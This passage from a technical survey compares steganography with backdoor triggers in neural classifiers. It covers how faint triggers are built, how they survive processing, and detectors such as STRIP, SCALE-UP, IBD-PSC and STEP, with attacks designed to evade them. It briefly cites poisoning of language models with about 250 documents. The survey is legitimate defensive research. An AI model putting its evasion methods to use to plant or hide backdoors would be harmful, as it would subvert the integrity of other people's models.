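Bernard and colleagues had found images that XuNet could hardly learn to recognise but that a better network could. A Warden who retrained XuNet would be almost guessing, while one who trained SRNet would still be right about 84% of the time. But SRNet's error more than doubled, and the two older detectors became much less accurate. By practising against one type of detector, Bernard and colleagues had made a generally safer embedder, which is more than Pevný and Ker's result would lead one to expect.

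The gains were smaller at quality 100. Bernard, Bas and colleagues report in *Optimizing Additive Approximations of Non-Additive Distortion Functions*, the conference version of this work, that eight rounds raised XuNet's error from 16.9% to 37.4% and SRNet's from 13.1% to 25.3%.

Some traces are too strong for this approach. JPEG images at quality 100 leave characteristic rounding errors when a program decompresses them, and a version of XuNet that examines these had a detection error of only 0.03% at 0.1 bits per non-zero coefficient. Bernard and colleagues could not make the procedure work at that payload. At 0.01 bits per non-zero coefficient, four rounds raised the detection error from 5.97% to 36.44%.

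The tables make convergence look more certain than it is. The 2020 paper proves that the rounds converge if the collection of possible detectors is rich enough and the sender can reliably evade a single detector. In the JPEG tests, the error mostly rose from round to round. With Backpack on ordinary pixel images at 0.5 bits per pixel, it rose from 15% to 20% in the first two rounds, then dropped and began to fluctuate. Bernard and colleagues call this overshooting, because the sender evaded all existing detectors by making changes that the next one could catch. They expect the fluctuations to disappear eventually, but lacked the computing time for more than eight rounds. When the sender practised against three types of network at once, finding the embedding costs for a single image took about 16 minutes by the third round. At that rate, 10,000 images would take nearly four months on one graphics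 processor.

The optimised embedder is also specialised. Bernard and colleagues reused embedding costs that Backpack had found for 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient to hide shorter messages. At 0.1 and 0.2 bits, the result was easier to detect than plain J-UNIWARD. Costs optimised on one source of images also failed badly on another. The detectors that guided the embedder were unreliable on unfamiliar images, so the sender faced the same problem of cover-source mismatch as the Warden.

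### When moving second pays

The value of moving second depends first on access to the actual detector. Tang and co-workers designed images to deceive Xu's network, and also tested them on two detectors that the sender had not used, GFR and DCTR. GFR is normally weaker than the network, with an error of 30.4% at 0.4 bits compared with 18.1%. On the adversarial images, GFR's error rose only to 35.3%, while the network's rose to 58.5%. DCTR's error rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Both of the normally weaker detectors therefore did much better than the network on images designed to deceive it. This agrees with Dworetzky and Fridrich's finding that a sender usually loses capacity by planning around the wrong detector.

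Keeping the detector's exact settings secret protects less than keeping its type secret. The sender in Backpack never had the Warden's final version of XuNet, only earlier versions that the sender had trained. Bernard and colleagues also point out that a sender might attack a substitute for the real detector, or use methods that need only the real detector's outputs, but they tested neither.

The number of tries can favour either side. In the game with two areas, a sender who can discard flagged photographs and try again needs only about 1.4 attempts on average. A prisoner whom the Warden punishes at the first flag has to succeed every time, and the chance of getting ten messages through is about 3%. An attacker trying to activate a backdoor is closer to the sender who can retry if a flagged input has no consequences and one success is enough.

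Retraining helps the Warden only if there are examples to train on. Bernard and colleagues' simulated Warden had 4,000 stego objects from the sender's final embedder and the matching covers. A real Warden might have none, or might not know that the embedder had changed. A Warden who stores old photographs can examine them again with a better detector, so the sender must worry about detectors that don't exist yet. But a backdoored model acts on a triggered input immediately. A detector retrained the following week can identify that input but can't undo what the model did.

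## How triggers are made and how faint they can be

Two requirements limit how faint a trigger can be. A backdoored model has to learn the trigger from training examples, whereas a steganographer's receiver has a key and knows exactly how to read the message. The model also has to recognise the trigger in new inputs, which somebody may have cropped, compressed or photographed before they reach the model. However, a trigger needs to convey very little information, which helps the attacker. Even choosing among 43 kinds of traffic sign takes only about 5.4 bits.

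### From patches to blended patterns

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used visible patches. Their smallest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit. They checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary image, so no unaltered digit could set off the backdoor. When the attack aimed to make the model misread one particular digit as another, it failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Such a patch resembles steganography only in that the writer and the reader agree in advance where the signal will be.

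Blending makes the patch fainter by mixing a pattern t into the image x:

$$x'=(1-\lambda)x+\lambda t$$

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen et al., 2017) introduced a method that blends a trigger into an image with weight λ. With λ = 0.1, a white trigger pixel raises a black image pixel by about 25 brightness levels instead of 255. When the trigger was a pattern of random noise, 115 poisoned training images gave an attack success rate above 97%.

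A pattern that covers the whole image spreads a signal so thinly that only someone who knows the pattern can add it up, which is an old idea from steganography and watermarking. Suppose a pattern raises 5,000 pixels by 2 levels and lowers another 5,000 by 2, while the image noise has a standard deviation of 10. The change is too small to detect in any single pixel, but someone who adds the first group and subtracts the second gets a shift of 20,000, while the noise in that total has a standard deviation of only 10 × √10,000 = 1,000.

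Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, used the simplest embedding method, writing a text into the last binary digits of the pixel values. They reasoned that neural networks can already detect this kind of embedding although people can't see it, so a classifier should be able to learn it as a trigger. If a classifier can learn to recognise a trigger from poisoned examples, a detector trained on similar examples probably can too, though those examples are hard for a defender to get.

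### A different trigger for every image

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack, known as ISSBA, that makes its triggers with a complete steganographic system. The system consists of two networks trained together. An encoder writes a short string into an image while changing its appearance as little as possible, and a decoder recovers the string. The attacker uses the encoder to mark the poisoned images. The victim's classifier is trained without the decoder and learns to associate the encoder's marks with the target label. Because the encoder adapts to each image, every image gets a different pattern.

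On 200 classes from ImageNet, with 10% of the training images poisoned, ISSBA succeeded on 99.5% of triggered images, compared with 99.7% for an opaque patch and 95.8% for a patch blended at 10%. The published distortion figures imply a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 11 brightness levels for ISSBA and 13 for the opaque patch. A steganographic embedder that changed every pixel by one level would score 1, so ISSBA's "invisible" trigger alters the image much more than steganography would. The blended patch also scores about 1 because it covers less than 1% of the image, but it is easy to see on a dark background.

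ISSBA's triggers are less specific to each image than they seem. When the researchers added one image's trigger to another image, it still worked 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% of the time on a collection of faces. They suggest that the rate is higher for faces because faces resemble each other. The high rate also means that the face classifier had learned something common to nearly all the triggers, which a defender could learn too.

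In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried triggers of this type on models from published apps. The triggers' success rate was on average 12.5% higher than that of an earlier attack that adds a visible extra module to the model.

### Triggers in textured areas

*Adaptive Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2023) describes an attack that places triggers in textured areas, an idea taken from modern embedders. The attack computes the cost that the embedder HILL would assign to each pixel and allows the trigger only where the cost is below a threshold. A network then generates a trigger for each image within the permitted area.

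Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, came closest to real embedding. Their generator computes a probability of raising or lowering each colour value by one level, then draws the changes at random, much as a ±1 embedder does. The table compares the average change per colour value, in brightness levels, with the attack success rate:

| Trigger | Traffic signs: change | Traffic signs: success | Faces: change | Faces: success |
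|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square | 0.195 | 100% | 0.202 | 100% |
| ISSBA | 4.957 | 99.98% | 5.813 | 99.88% |
| Random changes of one level | 0.007 | 99.87% | 0.022 | 99.96% |

On the traffic signs, the new trigger changes about 360 of an image's 49,152 colour values. With that few changes, an ideal embedder could hide at most about 0.07 bits per value. In Butora's tests, a neural network detecting HILL at 0.05 bits per pixel had an error of 38.9%, so a trigger this sparse could be hard to detect. But Zhong and colleagues chose the changes to influence a classifier rather than to avoid a detector, and such changes may leave other traces. Their attacker also trains the generator and the classifier together, which someone who can only add images to another party's training data can't do.

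### What the model has to learn

How faint a trigger can be depends on the model, the data and the number of poisoned examples. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared eight attacks under common conditions and found that a trigger's opacity mattered more than its size. Enlarging a faint patch from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised the success of most attacks by less than 10%, but most attacks failed rapidly once the patch was more than 60% transparent.

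A one-pixel trigger was often enough. Of the seven attacks that could use one, five succeeded at least 95% of the time, and the other two succeeded 90% and 78% of the time. The pixel was fully opaque, so the trigger was small but not faint. The researchers also accepted a loss of up to 5% in accuracy on clean images.

More complex images needed stronger triggers. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of 32 by 32 pixel images, the BadNets attack succeeded 72.4% of the time with a 3 by 3 patch at 20% opacity. On ten classes of larger ImageNet pictures, even an equally faint 7 by 7 patch succeeded only 11.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. An opaque 3 by 3 patch raised the success rate on the same ImageNet pictures to 90%. An attacker who adjusted the pattern and the model together reached 96.6% with the faint 7 by 7 patch, so control over training can make up for a faint trigger.

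Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured what happens to faint triggers when poisoned examples become scarce. BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image, and WaNet slightly warps it. The middle columns of the table refer to Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and the last column to a transformer trained on CIFAR-10:

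| Trigger | Typical change in brightness levels | Success, 5% poisoned | Success, 0.3% poisoned | Success on a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 12 | 99.97% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 23 | 99.4% | 84.2% | 99.0% |
| WaNet | 12 | 99.9% | 87.9% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 2.4 | 98.4% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

The faintest trigger worked almost perfectly, but less well when the attacker had fewer examples or the victim used another kind of network. The transformer classified only 80.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the convolutional network, so poor training may partly explain the results in the last column.

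Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive the relationship between strength and scarcity for a very simple model. It gives an input x the score

$$f(x)=w^{\top}x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2+c$$

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier, and the second responds strongly to inputs that lie far along the direction u. Let π be the share of one class that the attacker poisons, and A the strength of the trigger relative to the natural variation of the images. In the linear part, training shifts the weights by an amount proportional to πA. A trigger of strength A then shifts the score by πA<sup>2</sup>. If u points along the trigger, training also makes β proportional to πA<sup>2</sup>. The squared term multiplies this by another A<sup>2</sup>, for a total effect proportional to πA<sup>4</sup>. To keep the success rate constant as π shrinks, the attacker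 therefore needs

$$A\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(linear)},\qquad A\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(with the squared term)}$$

If the number of poisoned examples falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger to work against the linear model, but only ten times stronger against the model that learns a feature. In a test based on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of the examples poisoned, triggers of the same strength succeeded 15% of the time against the linear model and 97% of the time against the feature-learning model. The exponents behind the strength ratios were checked on points drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to image collections, not on the images themselves. Feature learning also made triggers more effective in full neural networks.

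Seddik and Seddik connect their result to the finding that about 250 documents can poison language models of very different sizes, but the connection is only partial. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the training data grows twentyfold, their formula still requires a trigger about twice as strong.

In the formula, the required trigger strength, measured in brightness levels, is proportional to how much clean images vary in the trigger's direction. (The paper's text describes this relationship the other way round, but the formula is clear.) So the natural variation in textured areas, which hides a trigger from a Warden, also makes the trigger harder for the model to learn.

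### Surviving the journey to the model

A passive Warden delivers a stego object unchanged, so the payload can be fragile. Saving a picture as an ordinary JPEG usually scrambles the lowest bits of its pixel values, which would destroy a trigger written there. Triggers often have to survive this kind of processing, which makes them more like digital watermarks.

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, took a published face-recognition model with a square trigger, altered the trigger after training, and measured how often the model still output the attacker's target. The unaltered trigger worked on 89% of pictures of people the model was trained to recognise, and on nearly all pictures of other people. Moving the trigger or covering part of it lowered the success rate most. Shrinking it lowered the rate more than enlarging it did, and covering its centre or upper left lowered the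 rate more than removing the same number of pixels at random.

Compressing the triggered image as a JPEG lowered the trigger's success rate by less than one percentage point in most tests. Printed triggers, which eight volunteers held up to a webcam, worked about as often as digital ones, although the model's confidence was lower. Pasquini and Böhme found no imperceptible change that brought the success rate below 50%. But their trigger was a conspicuous square at 70% opacity, so the result is weak evidence about triggers that change pixels by a single brightness level.

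A model that tolerates distorted triggers also responds to patterns that nobody planted. Pang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who trains a model on one trigger in effect installs a family of them. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports alternative triggers for four kinds of backdoor, built with changes of at most 8, 16 or 32 brightness levels. They scored below 0.29 on a scale of perceived difference where 0 means identical. So the planted trigger may not be the faintest one that works, and a defender who learns to recognise it may miss the others.

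### Does the square root law apply?

Under the square root law, a payload of fixed size becomes harder to detect as the cover grows. Some triggers also stay the same size as the image grows. Tajalli and colleagues measured the trigger used by DFBA, an attack that writes the backdoor directly into the model's weights, and found almost the same total squared change on every image set. On images with four times as many pixels, the average squared change per pixel was about a quarter as large, and the attack still succeeded every time.

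Whether such a trigger becomes safer depends on what the detector knows. The following argument is an inference from the law, not a published result. It assumes that filtering removes the picture and leaves independent noise of known strength σ, and that the trigger always adds the same amount a to the same k pixels. If a detector adds up all n pixels, the trigger shifts the sum by

$$\frac{ka}{\sigma\sqrt n}$$

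standard deviations, which shrinks towards zero as the image grows. A detector that adds up only the right k pixels sees a shift of √k·a/σ, whatever the size of the image. For nine pixels raised by twice the noise level, the average errors are approximately:

| Image size | Adds up the whole image | Knows the pattern and tries every position | Knows the pattern and the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 39% | 2% | 0.1% |
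| 256 × 256 | 49% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 50% | 14% | 0.1% |

The square root law stops applying once a defender has learned where the trigger is. In steganography, a secret key can scatter the changes differently in every image, so the Warden never learns where to look. A patch that always appears in the same corner has no such key, so a defender can learn its location. ISSBA's encoder partly serves as a key, since a defender without it cannot easily predict the next trigger.

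The defender still has to learn the place. One way would be to average the noise of M inputs, m of which carry the trigger, and look for pixels that stand out from a known clean average. Each triggered pixel then stands out by

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt M}\cdot\frac a\sigma$$

standard deviations. Among 65,536 pixels, chance alone produces peaks of between four and five, so the defender in this example needs m to be about 2.4√M. That is 240 triggered images among 10,000, which a training set with 10% poisoning easily exceeds. Among 10 million live inputs, it is about 7,600. An attacker who uses the trigger 100 times would stay far below that, so the defender would have to learn the place from the training data, from known triggered inputs or from the model.

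### The defender holds the receiver

The largest difference between steganalysis and trigger detection is that a Warden lacks the receiver's key, while a defender can have the model that responds to the trigger. Even a faint trigger has to change the output, so the model must amplify it somewhere between input and output.

Researchers can sometimes see a model respond internally to a trigger. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit classifier that responded specifically to the trigger. Their traffic-sign model had three groups of neurons near the output that became active only when the trigger was present. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks and measured how strongly the model's internal channels both react to the trigger and affect the output. BppAttack made some of the smallest changes to the images, but it scored 52 to 56 on this measure on the image collection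 CIFAR-100, while the other attacks scored at most 30.

In principle, a defender can look for the trigger's effect instead of the trigger itself. The defender can run an input, cover or blur parts of it, and run it again to see whether the answer changes abruptly. The defender can also record the model's internal activity on clean inputs and flag inputs that produce unusual activity by comparison, or search for small patterns that push many different images towards one answer. These tests do not require knowing how the attacker made the trigger, and the attacker cannot see the tests.

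The defender's advantage is smaller than having a steganographer's key, because the output doesn't show whether a trigger caused it. "Speed limit" is an ordinary answer, so the defender needs other evidence that it is wrong for a given picture. A backdoored model can also produce the attacker's chosen output when there is no trigger. The face-recognition model that Pasquini and Böhme tested assigned the target identity to 32% of clean pictures in which the face lay outside the trigger's usual area, while the clean version of the model never did.

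Attackers can also try to make the model's response to a trigger less noticeable, or even scramble the model to make the backdoor mechanism unrecognisable. Zhong and colleagues trained their model to represent triggered images internally in almost the same way as genuine images of the target class. Zhang kept the backdoored model's weights close to those of a clean one, but this required a stronger trigger. The limit on the trigger's strength rose from under 3 brightness levels to 12 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on traffic signs. The attack escaped a test of the model, but the stronger trigger gave a detector that inspects single inputs more to find.

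## Screening images for triggers

A defender can inspect an incoming image by itself, as a Warden does, or run the suspect classifier on it and study the response. The first approach comes directly from steganalysis and needs no access to the model. The second uses the defender's main advantage, which is having the receiver, in this case the classifier. Both approaches rely on assumptions about how triggers look or behave, and a trigger that violates those assumptions usually goes undetected.

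### Traces in the frequencies

The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses, represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness across the image (low frequencies) to rapid ones (high frequencies). Most of the energy in an ordinary photograph is in the low frequencies. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) examined eight kinds of trigger and found extra high-frequency energy in all of them. A pasted patch has sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Steganalysts look for the same loss of correlation between neighbouring pixels as a sign of a hidden message.

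Their detector is a neural network that receives the transform's coefficients. The defender has no triggered inputs to train it on, so makes substitutes by adding random rectangles, noise, shadows or faint copies of other pictures to clean pictures. None of the test triggers appeared in training. The detector caught an average of 98.5% of triggered pictures across CIFAR-10, a set of traffic signs and a set of faces. A network given raw CIFAR-10 pixels caught 1.4% of BadNets patches, compared with 90.5% for one given the coefficients.

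Zeng and colleagues report accuracy rather than false-alarm rates, but half of their test pictures were clean, so one can work out the false-alarm rate:

$$P_{FA}=1+\text{detection rate}-2\times\text{accuracy}$$

For BadNets patches, this gives:

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Patches caught | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 2.3% |
| Traffic signs | Traffic signs | 92.6% | 12% |
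| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 99.6% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then 100 clean traffic signs | Traffic signs | 96.0% | 17% |

The detector trained on CIFAR-10 caught nearly every patch on traffic signs because it flagged most traffic signs, with or without a patch. This is another example of cover-source mismatch. Further training on 100 clean signs and altered copies of them lowered the false-alarm rate to 17%, but the detector then caught only 46% of blended triggers, down from 96%.

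A physical trigger would be even harder for this method to detect. Zeng and colleagues mention glasses as a possible trigger for face recognition. If the person in the photograph is actually wearing them, the camera records them the same way as the rest of the scene, so the image has no pasted edge to find.

### Steganalysers against adversarial examples

Researchers have tried steganalysis directly on adversarial examples, a related kind of manipulated input. An attacker makes small changes to a picture, computed to make an unaltered classifier go wrong. In 2018 Schöttle and co-workers proposed pairing a steganalyser with a classifier trained to withstand small perturbations, so that the steganalyser would only have to catch the larger ones. In 2019 Liu and co-workers reported that SPAM and the rich model worked better on large photographs than on tiny ones.

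In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) considered both trials outdated because Schöttle's group had used a rudimentary steganalyser on handwritten digits and Liu's had used an old classifier and hand-designed features. They therefore tested modern detectors against modern attacks. They trained three detectors on 15,651 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pair an original and a copy attacked with the same simple method, and set each detector to a false-alarm rate of 5%. SRNet detected 93% to 95% of the images from each of four attacks, three of which were not in its training data. The rich model detected 65% to 80%, less than they had expected from Liu's results. The attack that was hardest for SRNet had only a 5.9% chance of fooling both SRNet and the classifier.

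Bonnet and colleagues then took the attacker's side. An attack usually computes changes in fractions of a brightness level, which the attacker must turn into whole numbers. The team chose these whole numbers using steganographic costs, while checking that the classifier still gave the wrong answer. Besides HILL and MiPOD, they used GINA, a scheme for colour images that encourages neighbouring pixels and colour channels to change in the same direction.

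| How the attacker chose whole numbers | Typical change in brightness levels | Caught by a colour rich model | Caught by SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overall change | 0.22 | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| HILL costs | 0.27 | 72.4% | 85.5% |
| MiPOD costs | 0.29 | 72% | 82.6% |
| GINA | 0.60 | 3.8% | 20.7% |

GINA changed the pictures nearly three times as much as the first method but was far harder to detect. The colour rich model flagged GINA's pictures less often than clean ones, and the attacker's chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet rose to 69.9%. Bonnet and colleagues concluded that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender, but they had not retrained the detectors on the new pictures. Retraining restored most of the accuracy of Tang and colleagues' network, so a defender who retrained on GINA's pictures would probably do much better than 20.7%.

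A steganalyser trained on suitable examples should detect many published triggers. SRNet caught changes of about a quarter of a brightness level, whereas ISSBA's "invisible" trigger has a typical change of about 11 levels. Suitable examples are hard to get because only the attacker knows the trigger, whereas anyone with a classifier can generate adversarial examples for it. However, the attacker has less freedom to reshape a trigger than an adversarial example, because the model has to recognise the trigger every time.

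### Blending in other pictures

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the strength of a typical trigger to detect it. If a trigger makes the model classify any digit as a 7, the model should still do so when the defender blends an input containing the trigger with a 3 or a 5. Blending an ordinary 8 with those digits should make the prediction uncertain.

STRIP makes N copies of the incoming picture, usually 100, and blends each with a different clean picture. The model assigns a probability y<sub>n,i</sub> to each class i for each blend n, and the detector computes the average entropy:

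$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

The detector flags a picture if the model's average uncertainty across blends of that picture is low. The formula doesn't measure whether the model's answer changes from one blend to the next.

The defender needs only clean pictures to set the threshold. In one CIFAR-10 test, their entropy averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 1% of clean pictures fall below 0.28, the threshold used in that test. Gao and colleagues ran five such tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The tests used small networks, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures in each. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed no triggered pictures in four tests and 1.85% in the fifth, where the trigger was a small square on a digit. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it missed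 0.1% of pictures whose trigger was 90% transparent.

This way of setting the threshold fails at the very low false-alarm rates a busy service needs. In the CIFAR-10 example, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would put the threshold at about −0.31, and entropy can't be negative, so the detector would never flag anything. Every triggered picture in that test had an entropy below 0.00000001, while the lowest value for a clean picture was 0.029. A threshold between those values would have separated the pictures without error, but a defender who has never seen a triggered input has no way to know where to put it.

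STRIP's assumption fails if the trigger works only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger succeeded on 98.2% of pictures from seven classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending can disturb the features that such a trigger depends on. The entropy distributions of triggered and clean pictures still differed visibly, but Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers without triggered examples to learn from.

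### Brightening the picture or amplifying the model

In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) brightened pictures instead of blending them, by multiplying all the pixel values, and tracked the model's confidence in its original answer. With a backdoored model, confidence fell for clean pictures but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. With a clean model, it fell for both.

The detector multiplies the picture's pixel values by, for example, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at pure white. A pixel at brightness 40 becomes 120, 200 and then 255. The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label, so the defender needs only the model's labels, not its probabilities. With five copies, the score has six possible values. If 5% of clean pictures keep their label in all five copies, every threshold that flags anything has a false-alarm rate of at least 5%. Clean pictures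 from some classes also keep their labels more often than those from others, so a second version adjusts the scores using 100 clean pictures from each class.

Guo and colleagues compared this version with other detectors against six attacks. These are some of the areas under the curve on CIFAR-10, where the full-image pattern is a faint disturbance designed to push many pictures towards one class:

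| Detector | BadNets patch | Full-image pattern | WaNet | ISSBA | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.989 | 0.671 | 0.475 | 0.498 | 0.758 |
| Frequency screening | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.461 | 0.497 | 0.745 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.971 | 0.830 | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.933 |

STRIP and frequency screening did no better than guessing against WaNet and ISSBA, neither of which adds the same pattern to every picture. Zhong and colleagues, however, write that existing invisible triggers cannot resist frequency screening. The result may depend on how the defender trains the screen. SCALE-UP's results are more even across attacks, but a detector with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 can still miss many inputs at a low false-alarm rate, as Yousfi's example from steganalysis showed.

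The theory behind SCALE-UP is also weaker than its test results. Guo and colleagues prove that triggered pictures keep their label for a simplified model, as the number of poisoned training examples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks poison far fewer examples. In an experiment with 0.4% of the training pictures poisoned, the trigger worked less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP's area under the curve was still above 0.95 for pictures on which the trigger worked, and above 0.8 for all triggered pictures.

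Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, point out two flaws in brightening. A clean picture of mostly black and white pixels hardly changes, so it can look triggered. In a triggered picture, brightening can turn the area around a white patch white too, so the patch disappears and the model changes its answer. There is also some evidence that SCALE-UP misses one kind of trigger. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports very similar scores for clean and triggered pictures of traffic signs, though it compares only 20 pictures of one class.

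Hou and colleagues therefore leave the picture alone and amplify the model. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise a signal a and then rescale it with two learned numbers, γ and β:

$$b=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation. IBD-PSC produces a series of amplified models by multiplying γ and β by a factor such as 1.5, starting with layers near the output and including more layers each time. An image's score is the amplified models' average confidence in the label that the original model gave it. In tests on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, WaNet and a third attack, confidence in that label stayed almost constant for triggered images as more layers were amplified, but fell for clean ones.

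Hou and colleagues prove, under an assumption about the distribution of the model's internal signals, that enough amplification makes a backdoored model assign clean pictures to the attacker's target class. The model already assigns triggered pictures to that class, along with clean pictures that really belong to it. The theorem gives no reason for the label of either group to change, so these clean pictures could cause false alarms. If all ten classes were equally common, they would make up a tenth of clean inputs. Amplification in practice is milder than in the theorem, so the number of false alarms from this source has to be measured.

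IBD-PSC requires full access to the model, some clean images and a network with batch normalisation. Hou and colleagues report that it worked against 13 attacks.

### Looking inside the model

Other detectors examine the model's internal activity. The model may give a triggered stop sign and a real speed limit sign the same label, but it may arrive at that label in different ways.

Beatrix, which Ma and co-workers published in 2023, compares Gram matrices. If f<sub>j</sub>(p) is the activity of internal channel j at position p in the picture, the matrix has the entries

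$$G_{jk}=\sum_p f_j(p)\,f_k(p)$$

Each entry is large when two channels are strongly active in the same places. Suppose one channel responds to red edges and another to small bright squares, and both are often active in clean pictures but rarely at the same position. A trigger that activates them together produces an unusual entry even if each channel's total activity is normal. The rich model's co-occurrence tables similarly record combinations of residuals that look ordinary one at a time. The defender needs a set of clean inputs for comparison and access to the model's internal activity. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Beatrix as particularly effective against triggers that change from one input to the next.

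Another method, TED, follows an input from layer to layer and records how close it is to clean examples of each class. A triggered stop sign might start close to other stop signs and end among speed limit signs, a path that clean inputs rarely take. According to Wang and colleagues, this can reveal a triggered input even when no single layer separates it from clean ones.

### An audio detector that sees only labels

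Many commercial services return only a label, which rules out methods that need probabilities or internal activity. Wang and colleagues designed STEP for speech models under this restriction. It uses STRIP's test to find strong triggers, which keep their effect when the defender mixes the recording with other speech. It also uses the opposite test to find fragile triggers, which stop working after a distortion too slight to affect a listener's understanding. For example, a trigger made of artificial room echo may fail when the defender adds a different echo.

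For each recording, STEP makes 15 mixtures with other speech and 11 mildly distorted versions, and checks which ones change the model's label. Two simple one-class detectors, trained only on clean recordings, each score one set of results. STEP then combines the scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less among clean recordings. Including the one for the original recording, this takes 27 queries to the model, most of which the defender can run at the same time.

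The main test used a model that identifies 251 speakers, with a fifth of its training recordings poisoned. Wang and colleagues report the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false alarms and missed detections are equally frequent:

| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 0.77% | 0.51% |
| Clip of environmental sound | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| Musical style effect | 18.97% | 8.13% |
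| Emotional tone of voice | 29.67% | 6.78% |
| Room echo | 30.19% | 7.53% |
| Average of seven attacks | 13.54% | 4.54% |

Each of STEP's two tests works better on some triggers than the other. The mixing test had an area under the curve of only 0.57 for emotional tone and 0.58 for room echo, while the distortion test reached 0.94 for both. For the fixed tone, mixing reached more than 0.99 and distortion 0.90. In a test with 180 recordings, STEP also detected every successful trigger that the researchers played through a loudspeaker and recorded on phones. Its average equal error rate rose to between 10% and 12% with two other types of network that recognise spoken commands.

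SCALE-UP did no better than chance in the main audio test, with an area under the curve of 0.50. The speech model adjusted every recording to a standard volume before processing it, which cancelled the detector's amplification. On another speech model without this step, SCALE-UP's area was above 0.98. TeCo, a detector that checks how predictions change when the input is corrupted in various ways, had an area of 0.05 for room echoes. It almost always ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing its ranking would have raised the area to 0.95, but a defender who had never seen a triggered recording would not have known to do that.

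STEP's average error is low for a defender who sees only labels, but at that rate the hypothetical service with 10 million inputs would still get about 454,000 false alarms.

### When the attacker knows the detector

The results so far mostly concern attacks that were not designed to evade the detector being tested. Some researchers have also tested attackers who knew the detection method, and several of them proposed a further defence in response.

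Zeng and colleagues attacked their own frequency screen with smooth triggers, which add no high-frequency traces. Simply smoothing existing triggers reduced the average attack success rate to 75.5%, but a trigger optimised for smoothness succeeded 97.25% of the time on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about one percentage point. They then retrained the detector. Training on one simply smoothed trigger did not help it recognise others. After training on the optimised trigger, it was about 82.5% accurate on a test of that trigger and caught 89.4% of other smoothed triggers on average. This defence depends on the defender having a good enough imitation of the attacker's trigger. Zhong and colleagues later designed their one-level changes with this detector in mind and report that the changes escape statistical detection.

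In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues trained a backdoored model whose predictions had similar entropy on blended triggered pictures and blended clean ones, so the two distributions overlapped. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. They argued that the model could still be detected because its entropy on blended clean pictures was always above 3.0 bits, while an ordinary backdoored model averaged 1.1. The maximum for ten classes is 3.32 bits, so the model's predictions were close to uniform on every blend. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that removes this clue by matching the entropy of triggered inputs to that of clean ones, so that no threshold separates them.

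Guo and colleagues trained a model so that its triggered images changed label when brightened, and SCALE-UP then did no better than guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.467. They found that a little random noise made this trigger much less successful but hardly affected an ordinary one, and they suggest adding noise as a defence. An attacker who learns of this defence could try to train the model to withstand noise as well, which they did not test.

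Hou and colleagues report that IBD-PSC resists adaptive attacks, but their theorem is only a limited guarantee of this. It shows that amplification can move clean pictures to the target class. The detector also needs triggered pictures to stay in that class, and an attacker who controls training can try to prevent that.

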